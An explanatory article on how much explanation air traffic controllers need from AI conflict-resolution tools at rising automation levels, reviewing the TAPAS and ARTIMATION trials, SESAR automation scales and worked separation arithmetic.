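# How much explanation air traffic controllers need from AI conflict-resolution tools at increasing levels of automation

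## The controller's task, the conflict tool and the levels of automation

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. En route, where flights climb, cruise and begin their descent, two aircraft must typically stay at least 5 nautical miles (NM) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A loss of separation occurs when a pair meets neither minimum, and a conflict is a predicted loss of separation. Tower and approach controllers mostly sequence traffic for the runway. *The Area Controller*, an entry in the online aviation-safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes the en-route controller's job as mainly finding and solving conflicts.

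Computer tools already warn controllers of conflicts. Newer ones, some built with machine learning, also propose a resolution, and research prototypes can implement it without waiting for the controller. How much information the controller needs from such a tool depends on what the controller still has to decide.

### One conflict, from detection to monitoring

Two controllers usually share a sector, the block of airspace they are responsible for. The executive controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as a new heading or level. The planning controller, whom some centres call the coordinating controller, agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave, and prepares the traffic for the executive. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives the example of a flight at 32,000 feet whose crew wants to climb to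 40,000. The planner checks whether the aircraft can reach that height by the time it leaves the sector.

The planner and the executive also catch each other's mistakes, although SKYbrary notes that this is not part of their formal duties. They presumably do this less where one planner serves two executives in different sectors, which the eATM Portal, a European planning site, lists as an objective.

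In an invented conflict, aircraft A flies east at 480 knots and aircraft B flies north at 450 knots, both level at 35,000 feet. Their tracks cross 64 NM ahead of A and 56 NM ahead of B.

The best guide to how a controller would handle this pair is a set of flow charts in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022). The researchers drew them up at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, which controls high-level traffic over the Benelux countries and part of Germany. They watched only two controllers, for two hours each, and filled in the rest from the literature, so the charts show only a common order of steps. Controllers compare levels first, because two aircraft that stay at different levels cannot conflict. They then look at the directions of flight, and they work out relative speeds, which takes more effort, only if levels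 and directions have not ruled out a conflict. A and B share a level and converge, so the controller needs to compare their speeds. The controller can select both aircraft in a Maastricht tool called VERA, which displays how long it will be until they are nearest each other, known as the closest point of approach (CPA), and how far apart they will be then.

Next the controller decides whether to act. A distant conflict may resolve without intervention, so controllers often wait. Under heavy workload they tend to act at once, because a solved conflict needs less monitoring. Most conflicts are routine, and the controller has a standard solution from training and experience. At a right-angle crossing, the controller usually sends the slower aircraft behind the faster one, so B would turn left. Controllers also often move a flight to a level closer to its sector exit level, or give it a short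 cut to a later point on its route. They rarely change speeds, because cruising aircraft can fly only a little faster or slower.

The executive now gives B its new heading by radio. The pilot repeats the instruction and the executive listens to this readback, because a misheard heading could leave the conflict in place or create another. Some centres also send clearances by text over a data link. The executive then watches B turn, checks that the gap opens as planned, and later issues a second clearance to return B to its route.

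### How a tool projects the conflict

The arithmetic behind a CPA display is short. Let r be B's position relative to A at this moment, and v its velocity relative to A. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the distance between them after a time t is |r + vt|. That distance is smallest at

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

and putting this t back into |r + vt| gives the distance at CPA. B is 64 NM east and 56 NM south of A, and relative to A it moves west at 480 knots and north at 450. The CPA therefore comes in 7 minutes 45 seconds, at 2.9 NM. The pair drops below 5 NM about 22 seconds before that. A tool that raised its warning now would give a lead time, the interval between the warning and the predicted loss of separation, of some 7 minutes 23 seconds.

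Working tools do this for many pairs of aircraft and follow planned turns where they can. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe the prototype from TAPAS, a European research project on explainable AI for air traffic management (ATM). The prototype projected every flight ten minutes ahead, using data that arrived every 30 seconds. It used the flight plan if the aircraft was keeping to it and the observed course if not. The look-ahead time varies with the user. The *Final Project Report* of one European project on controller tools gives 20 to 30 minutes as typical for the planning controller and 5 to 10 for the executive controller.

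All of this depends on the two velocities, and the wind alters both, so a displayed separation of 2.9 NM could end in a legal pass or a collision. If B meets 30 knots more tailwind than forecast, it passes A at 5.7 NM and there is no conflict. If it meets 30 knots more headwind, both aircraft reach the crossing point after exactly eight minutes.

Climbs and descents are harder to predict. An aircraft that climbs at 1,500 feet a minute when the tool predicted 2,000 will be 3,000 feet lower than predicted after six minutes, which is three times the vertical minimum. De Rooij and colleagues add that its ground speed changes and it meets different winds as it climbs, so the horizontal projection is less accurate too. It also passes through the levels of more aircraft, each of which the controller has to consider.

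A predicted path also depends on what the crew or the controller does next. A pilot may ask to go round a storm, or start down later than predicted. VERA extends present tracks in a straight line and ignores the vertical dimension. Even the last-minute alert at Maastricht, which uses only radar data, can go off for a fast-climbing aircraft that will level off safely below the other one.

Some tools replace the single predicted position with a volume that the aircraft could occupy. This guards against missed conflicts but also flags pairs of aircraft that would have passed safely. Looking further ahead gives the controller more time to think, but makes the forecast less accurate.

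### Who decides at each level

SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, publishes a scale of automation levels in its Master Plan, and TAPAS used the 2020 edition. As the level rises, automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action and then to carrying it out. Valle and colleagues put the dividing line between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the tool gives increasing support but a human always initiates the action, while at level 3 the human monitors.

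SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) revised the scale, which now has five levels, and also matches them to the separate AI levels of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The plan's five levels divide the work of handling a conflict as follows.

| Level, 2025 edition | Who detects | Who chooses | Who acts | Decision left with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
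| 0, low automation | Tool prepares the information; controller judges it | Controller | Controller | Whether to act, and how |
| 1, decision support | Tool and controller | Controller, with options from the tool | Controller | Which option to take, if any |
| 2, resolution support | Tool | Tool proposes one solution; controller approves or replaces it | Tool, after approval | Whether this solution should go ahead |
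| 3, conditional automation | Tool | Tool | Tool, under supervision | Which aircraft to hand over, and when to override |
| 4, confined automation | Tool | Tool | Tool, silently, within a set scope | How to supervise or take over when the tool reaches its limits |

Levels 1 and 2 are partial automation. The tool detects conflicts and proposes resolutions, but nothing happens until the controller agrees. At level 2 of the new scale, the tool may carry out the clearance, but only after the controller approves it.

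The highest level of automation in the *TAPAS* trials was level 3, although SESAR Joint Undertaking's project page refers to "fully automated action decisions", which sounds like the top of the scale. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes level 3 as the system implementing its own decisions while the human operator monitors it. A controller was still at the screen and could step in. The 2020 scale went up to level 5, and the 2025 scale has a level above 3 at which the tool works unsupervised until it meets a situation outside its scope. Results from level 3 are therefore evidence about controllers who watch a tool act, but provide little evidence about controllers whom the tool calls back after it has worked unsupervised for a long time.

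Level numbers can also mislead because systems with different numbers can give the controller similar roles. De Rooij and colleagues planned a system in which a computer separates some flights and sends them clearances, while the controller remains responsible for every flight and can take back control of any of them. They labelled it level 5 of the 2020 scale, but the controller's role closely resembles that in TAPAS at level 3, so the decisions left to the controller are a better guide than the level number.

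A small design change can also shift that decision within what looks like the same level of automation. De Rooij and colleagues distinguish management by consent, in which the tool acts only after the controller accepts its proposal, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the controller refuses within a set time. The proposal on the screen may be identical in both, but under management by exception a controller who is still reading it when the time runs out has in effect agreed to it.

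According to the 2025 plan, controllers still get limited support from conflict detection and resolution tools and give most clearances by voice. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 in 2030, at level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, at level 4 by 2045.

### What a tool can tell the controller

For the conflict between A and B, a tool could offer seven kinds of information:

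- The conflict itself: which aircraft, at what level, how long until they lose separation, and how close they will come.
- The proposed action, or advisory: turn B left by 20 degrees.
- The predicted effect: if B turns now, the CPA grows from 2.9 to about 11 NM. A fuller answer includes any new conflict that the turn would cause and the point at which B can resume its route.
- The reason: B is the slower aircraft, and the airspace to its left is empty.
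- The alternatives rejected: a turn of 10 degrees would leave only 4.1 NM, and another flight blocks the next usable level.
- The uncertainty: 30 knots of unforecast wind could remove the conflict or make it much worse.
- The tool's own health: whether its radar and wind data are current, and whether the situation lies within the range for which its designers built it.

Existing tools supply some of this without any AI. At Maastricht, the clearance menu marks headings and levels that would lead to a loss of separation within two minutes, so the controller sees the rejected alternatives while choosing. "What-if" functions show the predicted effect of a clearance before the controller gives it, and "what-else" functions show which other clearances are available. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* summarises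 tests in which the what-else tool proved especially important in dense traffic.

Only part of the list is explanation. An explanation is information about why the tool proposes or does something: the reason, the rejected alternatives and, where it affected the choice, the predicted effect or the uncertainty. Transparency is broader and covers everything the display shows about what the tool detects, plans and does, including explanations. When the coordinating controller at Maastricht sends a clearance by data link, the changed item in the flight's label briefly turns magenta on the executive's screen. This shows the executive what has happened but not why. De Rooij and colleagues suspect that the same highlight might be enough for most clearances from a computer, provided that the choice of flights for the computer keeps the controller involved in the traffic, but they had not yet tested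 this.

Researchers do not use "explainability" and "transparency" consistently. Valle and colleagues at one point describe explainability as a step beyond transparency and shortly afterwards call transparency the further step. Their conflict tool displayed the facts of the conflict and a ranked list of clearances, which they called transparency, but it had no separate component to explain how the model reached its decisions. So a finding that controllers wanted "no more explanation" from such a tool applies to controllers who already had a good deal of information in front of them.

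The decision in the last column of the table should determine which items on the list matter most. A controller at level 1 picks from several options and needs to see the conflict and the effect of each option. The tool's reasons for its ranking matter less, because the controller will weigh the options anyway. At level 2, the controller approves or replaces a single proposal. If it matches what the controller had in mind, a glance at the effect may be enough. If it does not, the controller has to find out quickly whether the proposal accounts for something the controller missed or leaves something out, and the reason for the proposal and the rejected alternatives can help with that.

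At level 3 the controller does not approve clearances but has to notice when to object to one. SESAR Joint Undertaking gives an operational understanding "that is not known to automation" as a ground for an override. An invented example is a pilot's remark on the radio about a storm ahead. To use that knowledge, the controller must see the tool's intended clearance and the assumptions behind it early enough to stop the clearance from going out.

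At level 4, the last item on the list is the critical one. The controller starts deciding only when the tool reports that it is nearing the limit of its scope, and a tool that fails to detect that limit sends no report. When a report does come, it concerns traffic that the controller has not been working. The controller then needs to know the state of every open conflict and which clearances are already under way before an explanation of why the tool chose them is much use.

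## The TAPAS trials: one tool at three levels of automation

The TAPAS researchers tested one conflict tool with Spanish controllers at automation levels 1, 2 and 3 and asked whether it had given them enough information. The controllers said it had, although the display did not explain how the underlying model reached its choices. The researchers concluded that controllers need explanations less than they need a tool they can trust. The scope of that conclusion depends on what the tool did, what it displayed and how the team tested it.

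### How the tool chose a resolution

The prototype worked alongside SACTA, the platform Spanish controllers use for live traffic, and received updates from it every 30 seconds. One component looked for conflicts, another chose actions to resolve them, and a third checked whether the aircraft then flew as instructed.

*Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) sets out the tool's rules for projecting flight paths. The tool treats an aircraft as keeping to its flight plan if it is within 2 kilometres of the planned route and its course is less than 20 degrees off, or if its projected path crosses the route. It assumes that the aircraft will keep its present speed and rate of climb, whether it projects the plan or the present course. It projects ten minutes ahead only for level flight. For a climbing or descending aircraft, it projects only as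 far as the next flight level, and an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute covers 1,000 feet in 40 seconds. If the version in the controllers' trial kept this rule, some conflicts with climbing aircraft must have appeared very late.

The tool had 32 possible actions for each flight. It could change the level by one step, turn the aircraft 10 or 20 degrees to either side, change its speed by 7 knots, send it direct to one of the next four waypoints on its plan, or leave it alone. Turns and speed changes lasted between 30 seconds and three minutes, after which the tool could choose again. In the invented conflict between aircraft A and B, which would pass 2.9 NM apart, flying B 7 knots faster all the way to the crossing would widen the gap only to 3.6 NM, so the tool would have to turn one of the aircraft or change its level.

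The tool learned which action to choose by reinforcement learning: a program tries out actions in simulation, and a numerical reward scores each result. Each flight is a separate decision-maker, or agent, and all the agents share one learned policy. An agent takes account of the flights with which it is in conflict, and the network learns how much weight to give each of them. The designers wrote the reward as a sum of penalties, with most terms scaled to comparable sizes:

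reward = − course change − 0.5 × heading away from exit − 0.5 × height off planned exit level − distance from exit − speed change − change in climb rate − 10 × alerts − 5 × losses of separation

The "exit" is the point where the flight plan has the aircraft leave the sector, and an alert is a conflict only seconds away. The heavy penalties at the end train the agents to keep aircraft apart, and the lighter ones to disturb each flight as little as possible.

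This formula shows why it is hard to explain one clearance briefly and truthfully. If a controller asked why the tool chose a 20-degree left turn for B, the literal answer would be that the trained network gave that turn the highest expected score of the 32 possible actions. The formula contains the considerations behind the score, but nobody can tell how the network combines them for a particular pair of aircraft.

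Vouros and colleagues trained the model on traffic near Barcelona and tested it before the controllers' trial. Their best version was trained on 36 scenarios and resolved 90 per cent of the conflicts in six others. It used an average of 2.5 actions per scenario and added about a third of a nautical mile to the affected flights. A version trained in the same way on 30 scenarios resolved 67 per cent, and one trained on those 30 all at once resolved 37.5 per cent. The six test scenarios may have contained only ten conflicts, of which the best version resolved nine. Valle and colleagues, who report the trial with controllers, give no comparable figure.

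### What the tool displayed

A table on the screen listed the aircraft in each conflict and their altitudes, the separation minimum they would break, when the conflict would start and end, and the time of the closest point of approach. It also showed any earlier clearance that had caused the conflict. Red bars marked severity, a score that combined the predicted shortfall in separation with the aircraft's closing speed. A second table listed possible clearances for each flight, ranked by how likely they were to resolve the conflict. Controllers could hide any column they did not want. The display also included a three-dimensional map of the conflict.

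Controllers had asked for a lot of information during the design work, according to Vouros and colleagues. They wanted to know how the tool had assessed each conflict, why it had chosen its action, how the alternatives ranked and what effects each would have, including extra miles and flying time, new conflicts, and any departure from the agreed conditions at the sector exit. The researchers therefore had the system supply details as fine as whether it had used the flight plan or the observed course. For a flight with several conflicts, it could also produce a heat map showing how much weight its agent gave each neighbouring flight.

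The researchers doubted that a controller in the middle of a conflict would have time for this. They followed the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, under which a speaker should be relevant, clear and brief, and give only as much information as the listener needs. Showing detail all the time might add too much workload to justify its usefulness, so they let controllers request more.

### Three days in two Madrid sectors

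Controllers from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service provider, worked with the tool for three days in a real-time simulation. They handled two upper sectors of the Madrid control centre, Domingo and Toledo, one at a time and only above 34,500 feet. The traffic came from three busy summer days in 2019, and a pseudo-pilot flew the aircraft and answered the radio. The executive controller worked without a planning controller. The tool's display was on a second screen at first. The team later moved it onto the radar screen, which the participants found very useful because they did not want to look away from the traffic.

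The participants already knew the airspace, and they understood the conflict table and the proposed actions quickly, with little or no extra training. The three-dimensional map added nothing useful to the radar picture. They liked being able to hide columns, and said they would probably need only five items. For A and B, these would be:

- the aircraft involved: A and B;
- the time to the conflict: 7 minutes 23 seconds;
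- the separation at CPA: 2.9 NM;
- the best solution: turn B left by 20 degrees;
- when the flight should resume its flight plan: once B has passed safely behind A.

None of these items explains why the tool chose its solution. The controllers also left out the rejected alternatives and the uncertainty of the forecast. They dropped most of what they had asked for during the design, which suggests that requirements gathered before anyone has used a tool poorly predict what people will read while they work.

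The trial also showed that controllers need to be told when an aircraft should return to its route. The earlier requirements covered the length of each manoeuvre but not the timing of this return. A controller who turns B left has to turn it back later, and if the tool proposes only the first turn, the controller has to work out and remember the second. Valle and colleagues list incomplete resolutions like this among the things that may reduce trust.

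Although the tool ranked several clearances, the controllers preferred to see one by default and look up others when they wanted them. They did not always agree with its ranking. When they disagreed with a clearance, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict, whether the tool had proposed it or, at level 3, had already carried it out. But they wanted the solutions to follow basic rules, such as respecting an aircraft's ceiling and descending a flight that already planned to descend. Vouros and colleagues had not included the differing capabilities of aircraft in the model, so the tool could propose a level that an aircraft could not reach.

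This acceptance is understandable, since a controller has little reason to argue over a left turn when a right turn would have worked equally well. But Valle and colleagues describe no runs at level 1 or 2 in which the tool was set up to propose something unsafe. The trial therefore provides evidence that these controllers would accept an unfamiliar solution that worked, but almost no evidence about whether they would have spotted and refused a bad one.

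Most of the controllers said they did not want more information because conflicts often appeared with very little lead time, in which they had to understand the problem, choose a solution and instruct the aircraft. They also said that more information would not necessarily have improved the understanding they could usually get from their own experience.

These are two separate reasons, and each depends on the circumstances. Lack of time would matter less with a tool that gave earlier warning. Experience would help less in an unfamiliar sector, or with a trainee at the screen. The design of the trial also added to the time pressure, because the tool looked at most ten minutes ahead and no planning controller removed conflicts before they reached the executive. The answer "no more information" came from experienced controllers who worked alone, in airspace they knew, with late warnings.

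The controllers said the information was sufficient, but Valle and colleagues report this for the conflict tool as a whole, not separately for each level of automation. The trial therefore offers little direct evidence on whether the need for information changes across the three levels.

### The dispute over level 3

The participants considered levels 1 and 2 workable in the form they had tried, but their views on level 3 were mixed. They feared that controllers who only monitor would gradually lose their skills and then be unable to take back control safely when the tool failed in complex traffic. They thought level 3 would require enough training for controllers to take back control, and a degraded mode in which the tool warns that it is malfunctioning.

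That warning is the only information the controllers linked to a particular level, and it is not among the five items they picked for everyday use. This makes sense because at levels 1 and 2 the controller looks at each clearance before it goes out, so an odd proposal will often reveal a fault in the tool. At level 3 the clearance has already been sent, and the first sign of a fault may be an aircraft turning the wrong way.

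The team also tested level 3 with a malfunctioning prototype. In every run, the controller noticed the malfunction, took over and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues give this result little weight because they expected it of well-trained controllers. They do not specify how many runs there were, what went wrong with the tool, how long the controllers took to notice or how close any aircraft came to each other. The type of fault matters a great deal because anyone would notice a blank display, whereas a tool that handled every conflict except one would be much harder to catch. Controllers could also catch every malfunction in a handful of runs and still miss them at a rate that no control centre would accept.

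The malfunction runs do not settle the argument about skills either. The participants were practising controllers who had spent three days with the tool, and they were worried about colleagues who might monitor one for years. Testing that would require controllers who had worked at level 3 long enough to get out of practice, and control centres do not yet work that way. Valle and colleagues therefore call for further research before anyone treats level 3 as acceptable for conflict resolution.

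### Flow management, with a day to spare

Several months before the conflict trial, TAPAS tested a different tool for a less urgent job. Flow managers check the next day's planned traffic for hotspots, which are sectors and periods where demand exceeds capacity. They then delay flights on the ground or limit them to lower flight levels. The tool did this for all of Spain at once. It treated each of roughly 6,700 flights a day as an agent that could add up to ten minutes to its own delay at every step of the simulation.

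Here the researchers did build an explanation module. In *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings*, Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) trained a decision tree to imitate the learned model. The tree reaches its answer through a chain of simple tests, such as whether demand in a sector is above a certain number, so an operator can see which facts led to a delay. It also supplied counterarguments, the facts that would have favoured a different decision.

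This approach has two weaknesses. Some of the trees were up to 35 tests deep, far more than most people would want to follow for a single flight. The tree is also only a copy of the original model, and matched its predictions in about 90 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the day and the type of solution. Kravaris and colleagues rightly regard this as high fidelity, but in the remaining cases the operator would read a justification for a decision the model had not made.

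The operators spent three days with the tool, mostly learning the system, and completed eight exercises in manual, collaborative and automatic modes. They said the relevant information was there and the explanations were appropriate, though sometimes hard to find. They also complained of too much detail. The display could show how the solution had developed at every step of the calculation. The operators said they would not consult this at work, though it might be useful for training or certification. They would have preferred to see the effect on each sector, with totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected.

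Kravaris and colleagues saw the same pattern in the operators' behaviour. Operators explored the detailed explanations with interest while learning the system, but opened them much less once the operational exercises began. Valle and colleagues, whose conclusions cover both tools, similarly concluded that users needed and valued explanations in training but asked few further questions once they had understood the approach. Controllers may therefore seem to need little explanation at work partly because they received it in training. If an organisation cut explanations from training as well, its controllers might want more of them at work.

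However, the operators did go back to the detailed explanations when a solution was highly complex. For example, the tool might delay a flight that was not originally in any hotspot, because measures for other flights had created a new one on its route. Such a delay would seem pointless to an operator in Madrid, who normally looks after only the local airspace. The operators also found that a solution did not always work if they adopted only some of the proposed measures, so they needed to trace which measure depended on which.

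A conflict tool can produce the same kind of surprise, for example if it turns a third aircraft to make room for B. The flow manager can spend a while finding out why, but the controller may have only a few minutes for everything. Valle and colleagues conclude that when a solution is too complex, a human has neither the time nor the ability to understand its explanation. It is probably sensible to restrict the tool to resolutions that a controller can grasp from the traffic picture, even if they add a few miles.

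The flow managers were open to level 3 and thought it feasible without much explanation, provided that the tool worked and they could build trust through regular use. They already relied on Eurocontrol's CASA algorithm, which automatically assigns delays when someone restricts the traffic into a sector. Valle and colleagues describe CASA as a black box to the operators, who trust it because it solves the imbalances.

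The figures in Kravaris and colleagues make this precedent less reassuring. They counted the hotspots in Spanish airspace on three days in July 2019, before and after applying the delays that the existing system assigned. The number went from 100 to 99 on the first day, from 79 to 81 on the second and from 92 to 74 on the third. Their own model left about 38, 5 and 5, but with roughly four times as much delay per flight. The count uses their own definition of a hotspot, and flow managers deliberately leave some problems for the day itself. Still, people seem able to trust an opaque algorithm that leaves much of the problem unsolved, perhaps because they are used to it and someone else can deal with the rest later. By contrast, a controller has only minutes to deal with a problem that a conflict tool leaves unsolved.

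### Whether reliability matters more than explanation

Valle and colleagues state their conclusion most firmly for conflict resolution, where they rank robustness and safety above transparency and explainability. They say that trust comes from watching the tool perform well, and that it builds slowly but can be destroyed quickly by one bad failure.

There are good reasons to accept this view. Users of two quite different tools, one with an elaborate explanation module and one without any, gave broadly the same answer. Explanations can't make up for a tool that often proposes poor clearances, and if the proposals are nearly always good, a busy controller gains little from reading the reasons for each. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, José Manuel Cordero, who coordinated TAPAS, makes a comparison with chess, where some moves need no explanation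 and others need a little or a lot. Beyond a certain point, he says, the explanation is too complex to help and users have to trust the logic.

However, the trial could not establish the general claim because nobody compared the conflict tool with and without explanations. After the flow managers' complaints, the team had kept the new display sparse. The controllers judged only that version and guessed that more information would not have helped. They may well have been right, but people are not always good at predicting which information would have changed their minds, especially about a problem they did not notice.

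Reliability also serves a different purpose from explanation. It is an average over many conflicts, while a controller at level 2 has to decide about one. Suppose a tool is right 99 times in 100, which is well above the success rate of the best version tested by Vouros and colleagues. This is a strong reason to accept its proposals in general, but it doesn't help the controller identify the wrong one. For that, the controller needs some sign that this case is different, such as an out-of-date wind forecast or a nearby aircraft that the tool has left out of its calculation. A high success rate may even make the wrong proposal harder to find, because the controller gets used to saying yes.

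Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Valle and colleagues report that users wanted to see the impact of a solution before they decided, but do not count this as an explanation. Yet an effect that decides the choice is also a reason for it. "Turn B left, which gives 11 NM of separation and no new conflict" justifies the turn without any reference to neural networks. The controllers did without an account of the model's inner workings, which is a much narrower finding than that they do not need to know why.

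Kravaris and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that trust depends mainly on the quality of the solutions, but add that suitable explanation facilities have to help build it. The official summaries put more weight on explanation. After the flow-management trial, the SESAR Joint Undertaking announced that the results helped to confirm explainability as a key element of trust. On its project page, it adds that an air traffic controller needs a deeper understanding of the AI's solutions than an operator whose work is not safety-critical. In the trials, however, the flow managers had the deep explanations and the controllers had the brief display. The project page and the trial report are compatible only if controllers get their deeper understanding from training and experience, before the conflict arises.

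These findings come from questionnaires, debriefings and over-the-shoulder observation of the participants. Neither Valle and colleagues nor Kravaris and colleagues give the number of participants, though Kravaris and colleagues explain that it allowed only a qualitative analysis. Such figures would belong in the project's Validation Report, a deliverable listed in CORDIS's *Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System*. In *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers*, Papadopoulos, Bastas and colleagues (2024) call the conflict tool ResoLver and write that controllers validated its transparency in simulated real-world settings. The TAPAS researchers use "validation" for the trials themselves, so "validated" need not mean that the transparency proved adequate.

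Measurements are lacking partly because TAPAS was at an early stage. According to CORDIS, it fully reached the first technology readiness level and only partly the second, on a scale where the ninth and last level means a system is in operation. Kravaris and colleagues note that a project this early did not have to collect the data that certification or safety tests would require. Valle and colleagues recommend that later studies use more extensive measures of human performance. To learn how much explanation controllers need, the most useful next step would be to give them the same solution with different amounts of explanation and see whether their decisions change.

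## The ARTIMATION trial: three amounts of explanation for the same solution

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project on explainable AI, compared different amounts of explanation for the same solution, which TAPAS had not done. It showed controllers an algorithm's solutions in three ways, from bare instructions to a sequence of pictures with alternatives. Shahina Begum of Mälardalen University in Sweden, which hosted the project, described the approach as making AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable" in CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, published while the tests were under way. The experienced controllers who took part preferred the display with the least explanation.

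### How the algorithm found a resolution

ARTIMATION used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting and randomly changing them. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe each candidate as a complete set of flight paths for the aircraft involved, some with added turns and some unchanged. The algorithm scores every candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are, and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus a few weaker ones so that the search does not narrow too early. It then alters some candidates at random, combines parts of others, scores the new set and repeats the process.

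These criteria can lead to a different solution from the controller's. In the invented conflict between A and B, the usual rule is to send B, the slower aircraft, behind A, which requires B to turn left by 20 degrees. But B is due at the crossing half a minute before A. If A turns right by only 5 degrees, it passes behind B and the two stay 6.9 NM apart. Both solutions need one turn and one return to the route, so an algorithm that counts instructions and distance would probably turn A. A controller who expected to turn B might wonder why the algorithm chose A.

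The algorithm's answer is easier to explain than the neural network's answer in TAPAS. The designers chose three criteria that anyone can understand, and the search leaves a record of the candidates it tried. The project built its explanations from that record.

### Three displays of one solution

The researchers called the simplest display the "black box". It drew the proposed paths in different colours and marked the smallest distance between the aircraft in yellow. It also placed numbered instructions along the paths at the points where the controller should give them. For A and B, it would show a 5-degree right turn for A, 6.9 NM at the closest point, and the place where A turns back.

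Despite its name, this display showed the controller both the proposed action and its predicted effect. It also showed when each turn should happen, which solved a problem from the TAPAS trial. Hurter and colleagues point out that the controllers' existing system only showed which aircraft were in conflict. The trial therefore compared a little information with a lot, and had no condition in which the controller received an instruction without its effect.

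The heat map also showed what the algorithm had explored. Green areas showed where an aircraft could safely fly, and red areas showed where its path would lead to a conflict. In one of the paper's examples, one flight could keep to its path or turn left, while two others had to turn left. The point along the path where green changed to red showed how long the controller could delay a turn.

Every candidate in such a map contains paths for all the aircraft, so a green path for B may come from candidates in which A turned as well. If the map merges the candidates, a controller who picks one green path for each aircraft could end up with two incompatible paths. Hurter and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

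The third display, the storyboard, showed the solution as a series of pictures, one for each step. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do after a delay. For A and B, the alternative might be the left turn for B. The limit solution would show that after four minutes, the same 5-degree turn by A would leave only 4.8 NM between the aircraft, which is below the minimum.

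### Who took part and what they did

According to CORDIS, the tests ran from July to October 2022. The researchers recruited 21 experts and students through ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, and through their own contacts. The experts were 41 on average. Seven were instructors, and the others were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were 22 on average and were about to leave for their first control centre.

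The paper's abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section gives 11 experts and 10 students. The methods section is probably right. Its numbers fit the counts from the debriefings, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the same numbers, citing the project's validation report.

The researchers took a traffic recording from 2016, placed it in a fictitious training sector and altered it to create conflicts. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and asked three controllers to check the difficulty. Each participant saw three conflicts with each display, and the first of the three was a warm-up. The researchers varied which conflicts went with which display and in what order, so that an easy conflict or a tired participant would not favour one display.

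For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic. The tool's solution then appeared for up to 60 seconds, and participants could move on after 30. Next, they drew their own solution and answered questions about whether the tool's solution was easy to understand, why the tool had generated it and whether it was acceptable. After each display, they completed a second questionnaire on usability, trust, situational awareness and expected performance at work. Sensors recorded brain activity and skin conductance.

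The drawings could have shown whether explanation changed anybody's decision, but Hurter and colleagues report no analysis of them. Their performance figures are participants' opinions of whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate. The trial measured how people felt about the displays. Hurter and colleagues describe no conflict in which the algorithm's proposal was unsafe, so the trial did not test whether the displays helped participants catch a mistake.

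### The ratings

The researchers tested whether the differences were statistically significant. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

As a group, the participants understood the bare solution better than the storyboard (p = 0.030). They also found it more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). Acceptability combined wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface. They rated the bare solution as more usable than the storyboard, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). With this many comparisons among 21 people, one or two of the weaker results could easily be due to chance, but the difference in acceptability between the bare solution and the storyboard is much firmer.

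Most of the difference came from the experts, who found the bare solution more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.021) and the storyboard (p = 0.002). The students' acceptability ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The students rated all three higher than the experts did, and reported better understanding (p = 0.018) and more trust in the proposals (p = 0.009). They also agreed with the proposed solutions more often than the experts did, most clearly with the heat map.

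Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, even though the project aimed to build trust through explanation. The participants spent less than two hours in the laboratory, including the briefing and sensor fitting, which may have been too short for a difference to emerge.

The paper's average scores, shown in the table below, describe nine experts, while the p-values above come from the full trial of 21 people. Nearly all the averages are multiples of one-ninth, such as 4.56 and 3.67, which 21 people would not produce. They also match the averages in an earlier report on nine experts, *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), except for one figure that is probably a misprint in the later paper.

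| Nine experts, average from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand: easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand: hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it: easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it: hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
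| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The third and fourth rows matter most. The heat map and storyboard were meant to show why the algorithm had chosen its solution, yet the experts felt they understood this no better than with the solution alone. In the hard conflicts, where an explanation could have added most, the three averages are identical. The richer displays also made the solution harder to read, so it is not surprising that the experts disliked them. These results are evidence against the two designs, but weaker evidence against giving a short, clear reason, such as "A reaches the crossing second, so a small turn is enough", because neither display offered one as Hurter and colleagues describe them.

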